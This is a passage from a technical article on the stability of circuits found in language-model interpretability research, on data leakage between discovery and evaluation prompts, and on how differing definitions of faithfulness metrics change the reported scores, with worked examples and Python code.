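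Some low overlap values reflect differences in circuit size more than disagreement. For IOI in the base Llama model, one configuration returned a 448-edge circuit whose overlap with the seven-edge median circuit was 0.016. This is the highest value possible for these sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. Analysts comparing circuits of different sizes should therefore also report what share of the smaller circuit the larger one contains.

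Equal errors can also mislead, because circuits with the same error don't necessarily perform the same function. Five of the seven IOI circuits in Llama Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, and several pairs overlapped little, yet all five had an error of 0.69 and the same divergence to two digits. The scores probably match because none of these circuits has much effect and each score mostly reflects the ablation of nearly everything else in the model.

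When the researchers varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Together these contained only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges, but just four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

### The overlap that chance produces

A Jaccard index means little without knowing what two random circuits would score. Suppose two people each pick $k$ of $n$ edges at random. Each of the first person's $k$ edges has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the second person's set, so the sets share $k^2/n$ edges on average. Together they contain $2k - k^2/n$ different edges. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives approximately the expected Jaccard index:

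$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/n}{2k - k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}$$

Two random circuits of 200 edges each, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, share about one edge on average. Their expected Jaccard overlap is about 200/64,782, or 0.003, so even an overlap of 0.3 is about 100 times what chance would produce.

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs often keep a large share of the model, which raises the chance level. It is 0.3/1.7, or 0.18, for circuits that keep 30% of the nodes, and 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, for circuits that keep 70%.

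Seth and colleagues, who describe the CircuitKIT library, report strong stability for EAP-IG in six model families on IOI and Greater-Than, with mean overlaps between 0.80 and 0.92 in all twelve cases. Their sparsity setting of 0.3 removes only 30% of the nodes, so in Llama-3.2-1B it keeps 371 of 528. Two random selections of that size would share about 261 nodes, an overlap of 0.54. The reported overlap for this model on IOI is 0.833, which corresponds to about 337 shared nodes.

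One can rescale the index so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$J_{\text{adj}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{chance}}}{1 - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The range of 0.80 to 0.92 then becomes roughly 0.57 to 0.83. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap average of 0.561 hardly changes, because their circuits keep so few edges. The two results therefore conflict less than they seemed to, although one concerns nodes and the other edges.

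The Llama circuits can also be compared by the nodes they leave out. Each circuit omits 157 nodes, and two typical circuits share about 123 of these, an overlap of 0.64. For pruning the model, this figure matters more than the 0.833 overlap among the nodes kept. The selections still agree far more than chance would predict, but each value is an average over only three pairs of circuits, because there were three resamples.

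It is not entirely clear which set the library counts as the circuit. Its summary for one GPT-2 run on IOI gives a circuit size of 46, which is 30% of that model's 156 heads and MLPs. If Seth and colleagues computed the overlaps on sets of that relative size, the chance level would be 0.18 and their claim of high stability would be much stronger. Papers that report stability should therefore state $k$ and $n$ next to the Jaccard index.

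### Better scores and different templates

Part of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG estimates scores, and a better estimate might reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and record the gradient at each step. If $a^k$ is one number in an edge's activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the scores are

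$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step, which matters when an activation moves quickly exactly where the output ignores it. An example from Wu and colleagues, reduced here to three steps, shows the consequence for the ranking:

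| | Edge A: movement × gradient | Edge B: movement × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/3 × 1 | 1 × 1/3 |
| Step 2 | 1 × 0 | 1 × 1/3 |
| Step 3 | 1/3 × 1 | 1 × 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG score | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Edge A changes by 5/3 and its average gradient is 2/3, so EAP-IG gives it a score of 1.11 and ranks it above B, which has the larger effect. The EAP-IG scores in the published proof are three times the correct values because a change of variable omits a factor of 1/3, but the ranking is the same. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Transformers don't have this structure, because later layers process what earlier ones wrote.

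The theorem also concerns accuracy rather than stability, and an inaccurate score can be stable, so the evidence for CEAP's stability comes from experiments. For each task, Wu and colleagues took a pool of about 10,000 prompts and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement, which avoids the repeated prompts of a bootstrap. They found a circuit from each subset and compared all six pairs of circuits at many circuit sizes, for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently more faithful. Each average overlap is also quite uncertain, because the six pairs come from only four circuits.

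CEAP did not remove the effect of changing the prompts' wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them all. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small should be treated with some caution, because even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, did not reach the level of faithfulness that the researchers used elsewhere.

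If the model uses different edges for different templates, a circuit averaged over many templates depends on the number of prompts from each. With 300 IOI prompts spread evenly over 15 templates, each template supplies 20 prompts. In a bootstrap dataset that number varies with a standard deviation of about 4, so one template may easily supply 14 prompts in one dataset and 26 in the next. Resampling within each template keeps these numbers fixed, and comparing the results with those of an ordinary bootstrap shows how much of the instability comes from their variation.

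Wu and colleagues give one example of a circuit that fails on another template. They found a circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, about eleven times the chance level. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.22, so the wrong forms became more likely. The second prompt's circuit worked better on the first prompt, where the difference was 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This single pair of prompts doesn't show how common such failures are.

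Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a limited number of circuits might cover most phrasings. They also tested whether models trained with most of their weights at zero use one circuit for all templates. On two programming tasks, with circuits of about 5% of the edges, the average overlap between templates was between 0.21 and 0.45, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen edges. Sparser weights increased the overlap between templates, but for one of the tasks, the overlap with circuits for the other task rose by a similar amount. Some edges evidently serve many purposes, so the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model is a more demanding baseline than random choice.

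### Different edges, same function

Low overlap shows that two searches kept different edges, but not whether the circuits compute different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their study to test the latter. They used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word and ten distractors, then sees the first five words again and must predict the target. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words differed. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band in the models' training data, and a control condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on three independent draws per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

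Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for different bands, and larger ones for rarer words, but these differences in edges did not reflect specialised function. They call this mismatch phantom specialization. When they scored every circuit on every band, edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. The mismatch was visible only when they kept exactly the selected edges and ablated all the others, which is stricter than the usual practice of keeping everything a selected component sends out.

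Even repeated draws from the same band gave circuits with different edges, probably because the model has redundant routes. When two routes carry the same information, ACDC can remove either one but not both, and a small difference in the data may determine which one it keeps.

Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that each of six trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, the same discovery procedure detected differences in both structure and function.

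The control shows that the method can detect a large difference, but it could still miss small ones. For the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, the advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, or about three to six prompts in a test set of 225. The circuits also record only connections between whole components, so the study could not detect differences between bands in token positions or in the features used inside one component.

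The result did not depend much on ACDC's threshold. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with the same five models, the circuits again had different edges but transferred broadly.

This result is compatible with the failed exchange that Wu and colleagues report. They changed the sentence structure and took each circuit from a single prompt, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the structure fixed and gave ACDC a training set of 1,050 prompts. An analyst who finds different IOI edges for common and rare names should score each circuit on the other set of names before claiming two mechanisms. If both circuits work equally well on both sets, the edges they share are a better summary than either circuit alone.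 Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the inputs, so their result does not show whether circuits found with different methods or settings also function alike.

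## Data splits and leakage

Researchers use finite samples of prompts to choose a circuit's edges and to measure its faithfulness. If they use the same sample for both, the faithfulness score is too high on average, because the search tends to select edges that happen to look important on those prompts.

An edge's measured score is its true average effect plus a sampling error, $\hat\mu(e) = \mu(e) + \varepsilon(e)$. The errors average zero over all edges, but a positive error helps an edge pass the cutoff, so the scores of the edges that the analyst keeps are biased upward. In the extreme case where none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges affects the task, and the errors are independent and normal with equal standard errors, the 200 highest-scoring edges will still average about 2.8 standard errors on the discovery prompts, and zero on new ones. Real circuits contain edges with large true effects,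 which would pass anyway, so the bias comes mostly from edges near the cutoff. It shrinks with more prompts and is probably worse for methods that fit the prompts closely, such as learned masks.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers who apply machine learning to other sciences have studied leakage for longer. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They sorted the errors into eight types, ranging from textbook mistakes to open research problems. They also re-examined the prediction of civil wars, where complex models seemed to beat logistic regression by a wide margin. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included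 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

Researchers also need to know which leaks to worry about, which a taxonomy does not show. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of leaks on 2,047 tabular datasets by comparing a correct procedure with one that differed by a single leak. The metric was AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

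| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler or similar preprocessing on all the data | close to 0 |
| Stopping training at the best test score | +0.008 |
| Choosing a model configuration by its test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

The leak in the first row of the table, which textbooks warn about most, did almost no harm. Roth attributes about 90% of the selection effects to noise, and the advantage of picking a seed disappeared by the time datasets reached 5,000 rows. Roth acknowledges that it is unknown whether these effect sizes carry over to text or to grouped data, and IOI prompts are both. The ranking is still a good reason to check first how a circuit study chose its settings.

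### Prompts on both sides of the split

The simplest leak is scoring the circuit on the prompts used to discover it, which can happen by accident. A script that creates `random.Random(42)` once for the discovery set and again for the evaluation set generates the same prompts twice. The same leak can happen with a public dataset. An example in the CircuitKIT paper by Seth and colleagues builds a discovery task from the validation split of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. That is fine as a demonstration, but anyone who prunes a model with the resulting circuit and then benchmarks the pruned model on that split has no held-out data.

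Clean–corrupted pairs create a less obvious overlap. Suppose the corruption changes the giver, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to". Each sentence is then the corrupted version of the other. If the dataset lists both as clean prompts, in separate rows, then each row has a swapped copy, with the clean and corrupted prompts exchanged. A random split that puts 80% of the rows in the discovery set will put the swapped copies of about 80% of the evaluation rows there too. Swapping the prompts reverses the sign of the activation difference in the edge attribution patching formula. It also reverses the sign of the metric, because the right answer changes, so the two reversals cancel. If the model responded linearly, the swapped copy would give every edge exactly the same score and add no new information.

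Shared templates and names are the most common overlap between splits of generated data. For example, an analyst has 300 IOI prompts, 20 from each of 15 templates, and each prompt uses two names from a list of 100. The analyst wants 240 prompts for discovery and 60 for evaluation.

| How the analyst splits | Evaluation prompts with a template seen in discovery | Evaluation prompts with both names seen in discovery | Identical prompts |
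|---|---|---|---|
| By row, at random | 60 of 60 | about 59 of 60 | about 0 |
| By template (12 and 3) | 0 of 60 | about 59 of 60 | about 0 |
| By template and name, before generating | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

A given name appears in any one prompt with probability 2/100, so it is missing from all 240 discovery prompts with probability $0.98^{240}$, or 0.8%. Both names in an evaluation prompt therefore also appear in the discovery prompts 98% of the time. A search for duplicate prompts would not reveal a problem with the random split, even though every evaluation template also appears in the discovery prompts.

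The analyst has to split the names before generating the prompts. If she splits them 80/20 afterwards, about a third of the prompts mix names from both groups, and others combine a discovery template with evaluation names or an evaluation template with discovery names. Discarding all of these leaves only about 153 discovery prompts and 2 evaluation prompts.

What to hold out depends on the claim. A random split is enough to test whether a circuit works on more prompts from the same 15 templates, but it gives no evidence about other phrasings. Circuits can depend on the template, so results on other phrasings may be very different.

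### Averages, probes and autoencoders

Evaluation data can also leak through the values that replace the original activations during ablation. If these values are averages over $n$ clean evaluation prompts from one template, each prompt's own activation makes up $1/n$ of the average. With 20 prompts, everything outside the circuit therefore keeps 5% of the signal that ablation was meant to remove, and to a first approximation the circuit recovers 5% of the behaviour it lacks. This adds 0.65 percentage points to the score of a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference, but 4 points to one that keeps 20%, so the scores of bad circuits are inflated most. Averaging over corrupted sentences with unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

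The analyst can also take the averages from the discovery prompts, unless the data is split by template. The analyst has to average within each template, and a template split leaves no discovery prompts that use the evaluation templates. In that case, the analyst can generate a reference pool by combining the evaluation templates with names that the evaluation set doesn't use, and use this pool only to compute averages. The evaluation templates then affect the averages but not the choice of edges.

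A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. It can learn to recognise the source of an example instead of the property of interest. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested for this in an audit of probes and other classifiers that detect rule violations. The original split was by case, and 68% of the test cases shared a source rule with the training data. Keeping only the test cases with unseen rules changed the overall AUROC by just 0.006.

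In one domain, however, it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of that domain's 200 test cases had unseen rules, and the audit attributes the fall to this small sample. With 18 violating and 13 compliant cases, the standard error of the lower figure is about 0.09, so the fall is roughly two standard errors. Chance would produce about one such result among 19 domains, but 31 cases are too few to rule out real leakage in this one. As the audit notes, the check has the least power where the overlap is greatest, which is a good reason to group the data before the split instead of filtering it afterwards.

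Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *The Model's Tell* (2026) did this for probes that detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 for system prompts. This is good evidence that the probes were not memorising individual examples, but shuffling would not reveal a template shortcut. If most attacks used one template and most harmless requests used another, a probe could score well by recognising the template, and shuffling the labels would remove that association as well as the real one. The study's separate tests on held-out content and held-out attacks are better evidence against shortcuts.

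Sparse autoencoders raise a similar concern. An autoencoder reconstructs its training text better than new text, so a circuit built from its features may look more faithful on the training text. This hardly matters when the overlap is a few hundred IOI sentences among billions of training tokens, but it matters much more if someone trains or fine-tunes a small autoencoder on the task prompts.

### Choosing the best of 20 settings

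Suppose an analyst finds circuits using 20 combinations of method and cutoff, scores each circuit on the same 100 evaluation prompts, and reports the best score. If all 20 circuits are equally good, the best score is higher than the others only by luck. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87, so the reported score is too high by 1.87 standard errors on average.

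If the logit difference under ablation has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, its mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.15. The optimism is then 0.28, or about 8 percentage points of faithfulness when the full model's logit difference is 3.56. A circuit that keeps 79% of that difference could therefore appear to keep 87%. Trying fewer settings helps only modestly, because the multiplier on the standard error falls from about 1.87 to 1.54 for 10 settings, compared with 2.51 for 100.

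In practice the errors are correlated, because the settings share the same prompts and many of the same edges. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two settings, $\sigma$ the standard deviation across prompts, and $N$ the number of prompts. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which setting wins. Only the rest contributes:

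$$\text{optimism} \approx 1.87\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the optimism falls from 0.28 to 0.09 (2.5 percentage points). Real differences in quality between circuits reduce it further, because the top score then partly reflects quality and not only luck.

More prompts also help, but only up to a point. If scores vary between templates with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and within a template with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the mean over $N$ prompts from $T$ templates has variance

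$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}$$

With three evaluation templates and $\sigma_t = 0.5$, the standard error cannot fall below 0.29, even with a million prompts. Templates are the scarce resource in an IOI study because somebody has to write them, whereas a program can generate any number of sentences from them.

A separate validation set keeps this optimism out of the final score. The analyst compares the 20 settings on the validation set, picks one, and scores it on the evaluation set, where the error in that score is independent of the choice.

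Researchers can also leak information by reading the evaluation examples. Suppose a researcher looks through the evaluation sentences on which the circuit fails, notices that many mention a restaurant, and adds a head that attends to places. The evaluation examples have now shaped the circuit, and a duplicate check can't detect this because nothing was copied between the sets. If someone reads evaluation examples before settling the hypothesis, the remedy is to move those examples to the discovery set and generate new ones for evaluation.

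### A procedure for splitting

The analyst lists everything that prompts can share, such as templates, names, places and objects, and decides which of these the claim should generalise over. Before generating any prompts, she divides each of those lists into discovery, validation and evaluation groups, and she then builds each prompt from a single group. The code below does this for templates and names and stops with an error if any two sets overlap.

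```python
import hashlib, random
from itertools import combinations

SPLITS = ("discovery", "validation", "evaluation")

def divide(items, seed):
    items = sorted(items)                  # same starting order everywhere
    random.Random(seed).shuffle(items)
    a, b = int(0.6 * len(items)), int(0.8 * len(items))
    return dict(zip(SPLITS, (items[:a], items[a:b], items[b:])))

templates = divide(all_templates, seed=108)
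names = divide(all_names, seed=109)
data = {s: generate(templates[s], names[s], n=300, seed=110 + i)
        for i, s in enumerate(SPLITS)}

def digest(text):
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

def contents(pairs):
    return {"templates": {p["template"] for p in pairs},
            "names": {x for p in pairs for x in p["names"]},
            "texts": {digest(t) for p in pairs
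                      for t in (p["clean"], p["corrupted"])}}

for a, b in combinations(SPLITS, 2):
    first, second = contents(data[a]), contents(data[b])
    for kind in first:
        shared = first[kind] & second[kind]
        assert not shared, f"{a} and {b} share {len(shared)} {kind}"
```

The check pools clean and corrupted texts, so it detects a sentence used as a clean text in one set and a corrupted text in another. For the same reason, `p["names"]` has to include the names substituted into the corrupted prompt.

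A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Saving the hashes lets a colleague confirm that she has the same prompts, and committing them to the repository before the analysis shows that nobody changed the evaluation set afterwards. The code uses SHA-256 because Python's built-in `hash` normally gives different values for the same string each time the program starts. A single extra comma changes a hash completely, so hashes find only exact copies. The code therefore compares templates and names as well.

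Roth assigned each dataset to a discovery or a confirmation half by hashing its name and source, so adding an item later doesn't move the existing ones. This method suits a long list of names better than a set of 15 templates, which could easily divide 11 to 4.

The analyst should use the evaluation set only once, after she has settled on the circuit, the ablation and the metric. Roth proposes enforcing such an assess-once rule in software. It is stricter than the reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, which allows repeated queries but uses techniques from privacy research to limit what each one reveals. The rule is awkward when the final score exposes a bug, but an analyst who has reserved some unused templates and names can fix the bug, generate a new evaluation set from them and report both scores.

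### The splits in MIB and CircuitKIT

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, has the most careful data design in circuit research. It provides four sets for each task: a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick comparisons, and a private test set that only the benchmark's server can read. Researchers upload their circuits or edge scores, and the server evaluates them.

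| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 2,484 | 2,484 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four disjoint groups and generated each split from a different group. Every prompt also has fixed corrupted versions, so researchers can't raise a method's score by choosing easier pairs. When a corruption replaces the noun in a colour question, the new noun comes from another question in the same split. One ablation baseline learns its replacement activations by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues trained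 these on the training set and used the validation set to decide when to stop.

The private set prevents people from reading the test prompts, but they can still submit repeatedly and keep the best score. With 10,000 IOI prompts, this gains them little because sampling noise is small. On 50 questions, a method with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the best of 20 independent attempts would average about 90%. Selection can also inflate scores on the benchmark's second track, where methods look for concepts inside a layer's activations. Mueller and colleagues report both the average over layers and the best layer, and the best-layer figure is optimistic unless other data determined which layer to report.

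Arithmetic prompts are harder to split, because each sum appears in up to six phrasings, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and "What is 27 plus 64?". If individual prompts were split at random, with 70% in training, 99.8% of the test prompts would have another phrasing of the same sum in the training set. Putting all phrasings of a sum in the same set avoids this.

Seth and colleagues use a simpler standard protocol for CircuitKIT, with 256 discovery examples, 256 evaluation examples and seed 42. Their description of it doesn't mention whether the two sets share templates or names, though they state that the 128 discovery examples in their studies of pruning and other interventions were disjoint from the evaluation examples. If both sets in the standard protocol come from the same templates, the scores show that the circuit works on further sentences of the same form. This is enough for their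 purpose of checking that the library's algorithms work, but a claim about indirect object identification in general would need new templates.

### Tasks small enough to enumerate

A narrow task may not need a held-out set. For example, there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. If a researcher tests a circuit on all of them, in one fixed phrasing, no untested inputs remain for that task. The score then has no sampling error, and the setting that scores highest out of 20 is the best of those 20 for the task.

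The objection is correct only if the claim covers exactly the inputs that the researcher enumerated. A paper that describes how the model adds numbers makes a broader claim, which also covers three-digit numbers and other phrasings. The researcher must also enumerate the corrupted prompts. If any sum can serve as the corrupted version of any other, there are about 66 million ordered pairs, and a study that draws one corrupted prompt for each sum samples only 8,100 of them.

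In benchmarks, there is a different reason to split a task whose inputs can all be listed. Mueller and colleagues generated every pair of one- and two-digit numbers and still divided the prompts into training and test sets. They compare methods that learn from data, including some that train a new representation of the activations. A flexible method could fit the individual sums without finding a general procedure for addition.

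Held-out prompts matter less when researchers know the true circuit. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, and it scores discovery methods by how well they separate true edges from false ones. A method that overfits its discovery prompts selects false edges, which lowers its score. In ordinary models, an inflated faithfulness score can go unnoticed unless researchers test the circuit on new prompts.

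## Metric definitions that share a name and give different numbers

Two researchers can score the same circuit on the same held-out prompts and still report different faithfulness, because "faithfulness" can refer to several formulas. The choice of formula is often given only in the code. Seth and colleagues point out that each research repository hard-codes its own ablation, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

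### Three ways to compare outputs

Most circuit studies reduce the model's output to one number per prompt. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, but some researchers use the probability difference, which is the probability of "Mary" minus that of "John".

Some tasks have many right answers. In Greater-Than, any later year is correct, so researchers add up the scores of all right answers and subtract those of all wrong ones. Wu and colleagues use the logit difference when comparing one token with another, and the probability difference otherwise. Summed logits are a poor choice here because adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but can change the summed difference. If the first year is 1732, there are 67 right endings and 33 wrong ones, so the difference changes by 34 times the constant.

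The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution. If $P(t)$ is the full model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the circuit's, then

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters because the first one supplies the weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues put the full model first and compute the divergence at the final position, so a mismatch counts most on tokens to which the full model assigns high probability.

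The metrics can disagree completely about one circuit, as in this invented example:

| | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Probability of all other words | 0.49 | 0.031 |
| Logit difference | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Probability difference | 0.49 | 0.93 |

The circuit matches the model exactly on logit difference, but its probability difference is nearly twice the model's. If all other words count as one token, the KL divergence is 1.03 with the full model as the first argument and 0.54 with the circuit as the first argument. The circuit preserves the relative probability of the two names but loses whatever raises the probability of words such as "the" in the full model. Whether that is a fault depends on what the researchers claim the circuit does.

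### Infinite KL divergence

Wu and colleagues found that KL divergence came out infinite for some models, including Pythia-160M. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, never returns exactly zero in theory, but computers round very small numbers to zero. In single precision, this happens when a token's logit is about 104 below the largest one. If the circuit gives a token zero probability and the full model gives it a nonzero probability, the formula divides by zero.

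Wu and colleagues saw exact zeros in both single and double precision. They left KL divergence out of their main results and noted that their experiments with it led to the same conclusions. In most cases code can avoid the problem by working with logarithms throughout:

```python
log_p = full_logits.log_softmax(-1)       # final position only
log_q = circuit_logits.log_softmax(-1)
kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(-1)   # one value per prompt
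```

A token whose logit is 150 below the largest one now has a finite log-probability of about −150. The fix fails only if a logit is infinite. In double precision, a probability rounds to zero only when the gap reaches about 745, and a gap that wide is a reason to check the logits before suspecting the metric.

PyTorch's built-in `kl_div` is easy to misuse. It takes the circuit's log-probabilities as the first argument, which reverses the order in the mathematical notation. By default, it averages over both the prompts and the vocabulary, so with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the result is 50,257 times too small.

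### What 0 and 1 mean

Normalised faithfulness takes account of the corrupted prompt as well as the clean one. Let $M_G$ be the metric for the full model and $M_C$ the metric for the circuit, with everything outside it ablated. For a clean prompt $x_1$ and a corrupted prompt $x_0$, Wu and colleagues use

$$\Phi = \frac{M_C(x_1) - M_C(x_0)}{M_G(x_1) - M_G(x_0)}$$

The numerator is the circuit's change in the metric between the two prompts, and the denominator is the full model's change. If the ablation uses activations from the corrupted prompt, $M_C(x_0)$ equals $M_G(x_0)$, because on that prompt the ablation replaces every activation with itself.

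The IOI study divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a baseline. Its corrupted sentences contained neither of the two names, so the baseline should be close to zero and the two formulas should nearly agree. They diverge when the corruption exchanges the roles of John and Mary. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one:

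| Circuit's logit difference on the clean prompt | Normalised faithfulness | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −3.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| −4.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

A normalised score of 1 means the circuit changes the metric as much as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model. A negative score means the circuit moves the metric in the wrong direction. A score above 1 means it changes the metric more than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative heads in IOI. A circuit that favours neither name scores 0.5 on one formula and 0 on the other, so readers can't interpret a reported 50% without knowing the baseline.

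The choice of ablation also affects the metric's zero point. Miller and colleagues re-examined a study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt instead, accuracy was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport.

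Clamping scores to the range from 0 to 1 lets them be read as percentages, but it hides errors. A circuit that scores 1.8 on every prompt would look perfect. One that scores 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half would average 0.6 after clamping, as if it had lost 40% of the behaviour. A negative score, which may point to a bug, would become an ordinary zero.

Normalisation can also hide a sign error. If the code computes John minus Mary everywhere instead of Mary minus John, the numerator and denominator both change sign and the score stays the same. The raw logit differences should therefore appear next to the ratio.

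### Averaging before or after dividing

The formula gives one score per prompt, and researchers have to combine the scores. Consider two prompts:

| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.45 |

The mean of the ratios is 2.45, which suggests that the circuit overshoots by a large margin. The ratio of the means is 2.00/2.05, or 0.98, which suggests that it is almost perfect. The circuit's error is smaller on the second prompt (0.3, compared with 0.4 on the first), but dividing by 0.1 makes it look much larger.

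The ratio of means is an average of the per-prompt ratios, weighted by each prompt's share of the full model's total change. Here the weights are 0.976 and 0.024, so the second prompt hardly counts.

The IOI study averaged before dividing. Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, and the same circuit scored substantially higher. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. For example, a prompt with a full-model difference of 0.01 and a circuit difference of 3 would score 30,000%.

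Wu and colleagues investigated where such extreme values come from, using unfaithfulness, $|1-\Phi|$, which is 0 for a perfect circuit. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases of the form "The teachers from the schools". Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, so the circuit's error was about 20 times the size of the model's change. They had searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the high value could not have come from a poor fit between this prompt and an average circuit.

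Adding edges did not reliably lower unfaithfulness either. On the same prompt, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits reached about 80. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence, so Wu and colleagues also report a pessimistic version of the metric, which is the worst value at the given circuit size or any larger size they tested.

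On prompts with extreme scores, the full model's change tended to be close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model, before division, tended to grow with the size of the model's change. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores mostly result from normalisation and are largely harmless.

Their own analysis suggests that on prompts where the model's change is small, importance is spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. The circuit does explain those prompts less completely, although the behaviour it fails to explain is slight.

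Miller and colleagues worry more about the variation. They argue that a circuit can be right on average because overshoots on some prompts balance shortfalls on others. Tiny denominators explain the most extreme values, but outliers can't explain why the middle half of the IOI scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Small denominators may contribute to this spread too, so per-prompt gaps in logits would be better evidence than percentages.

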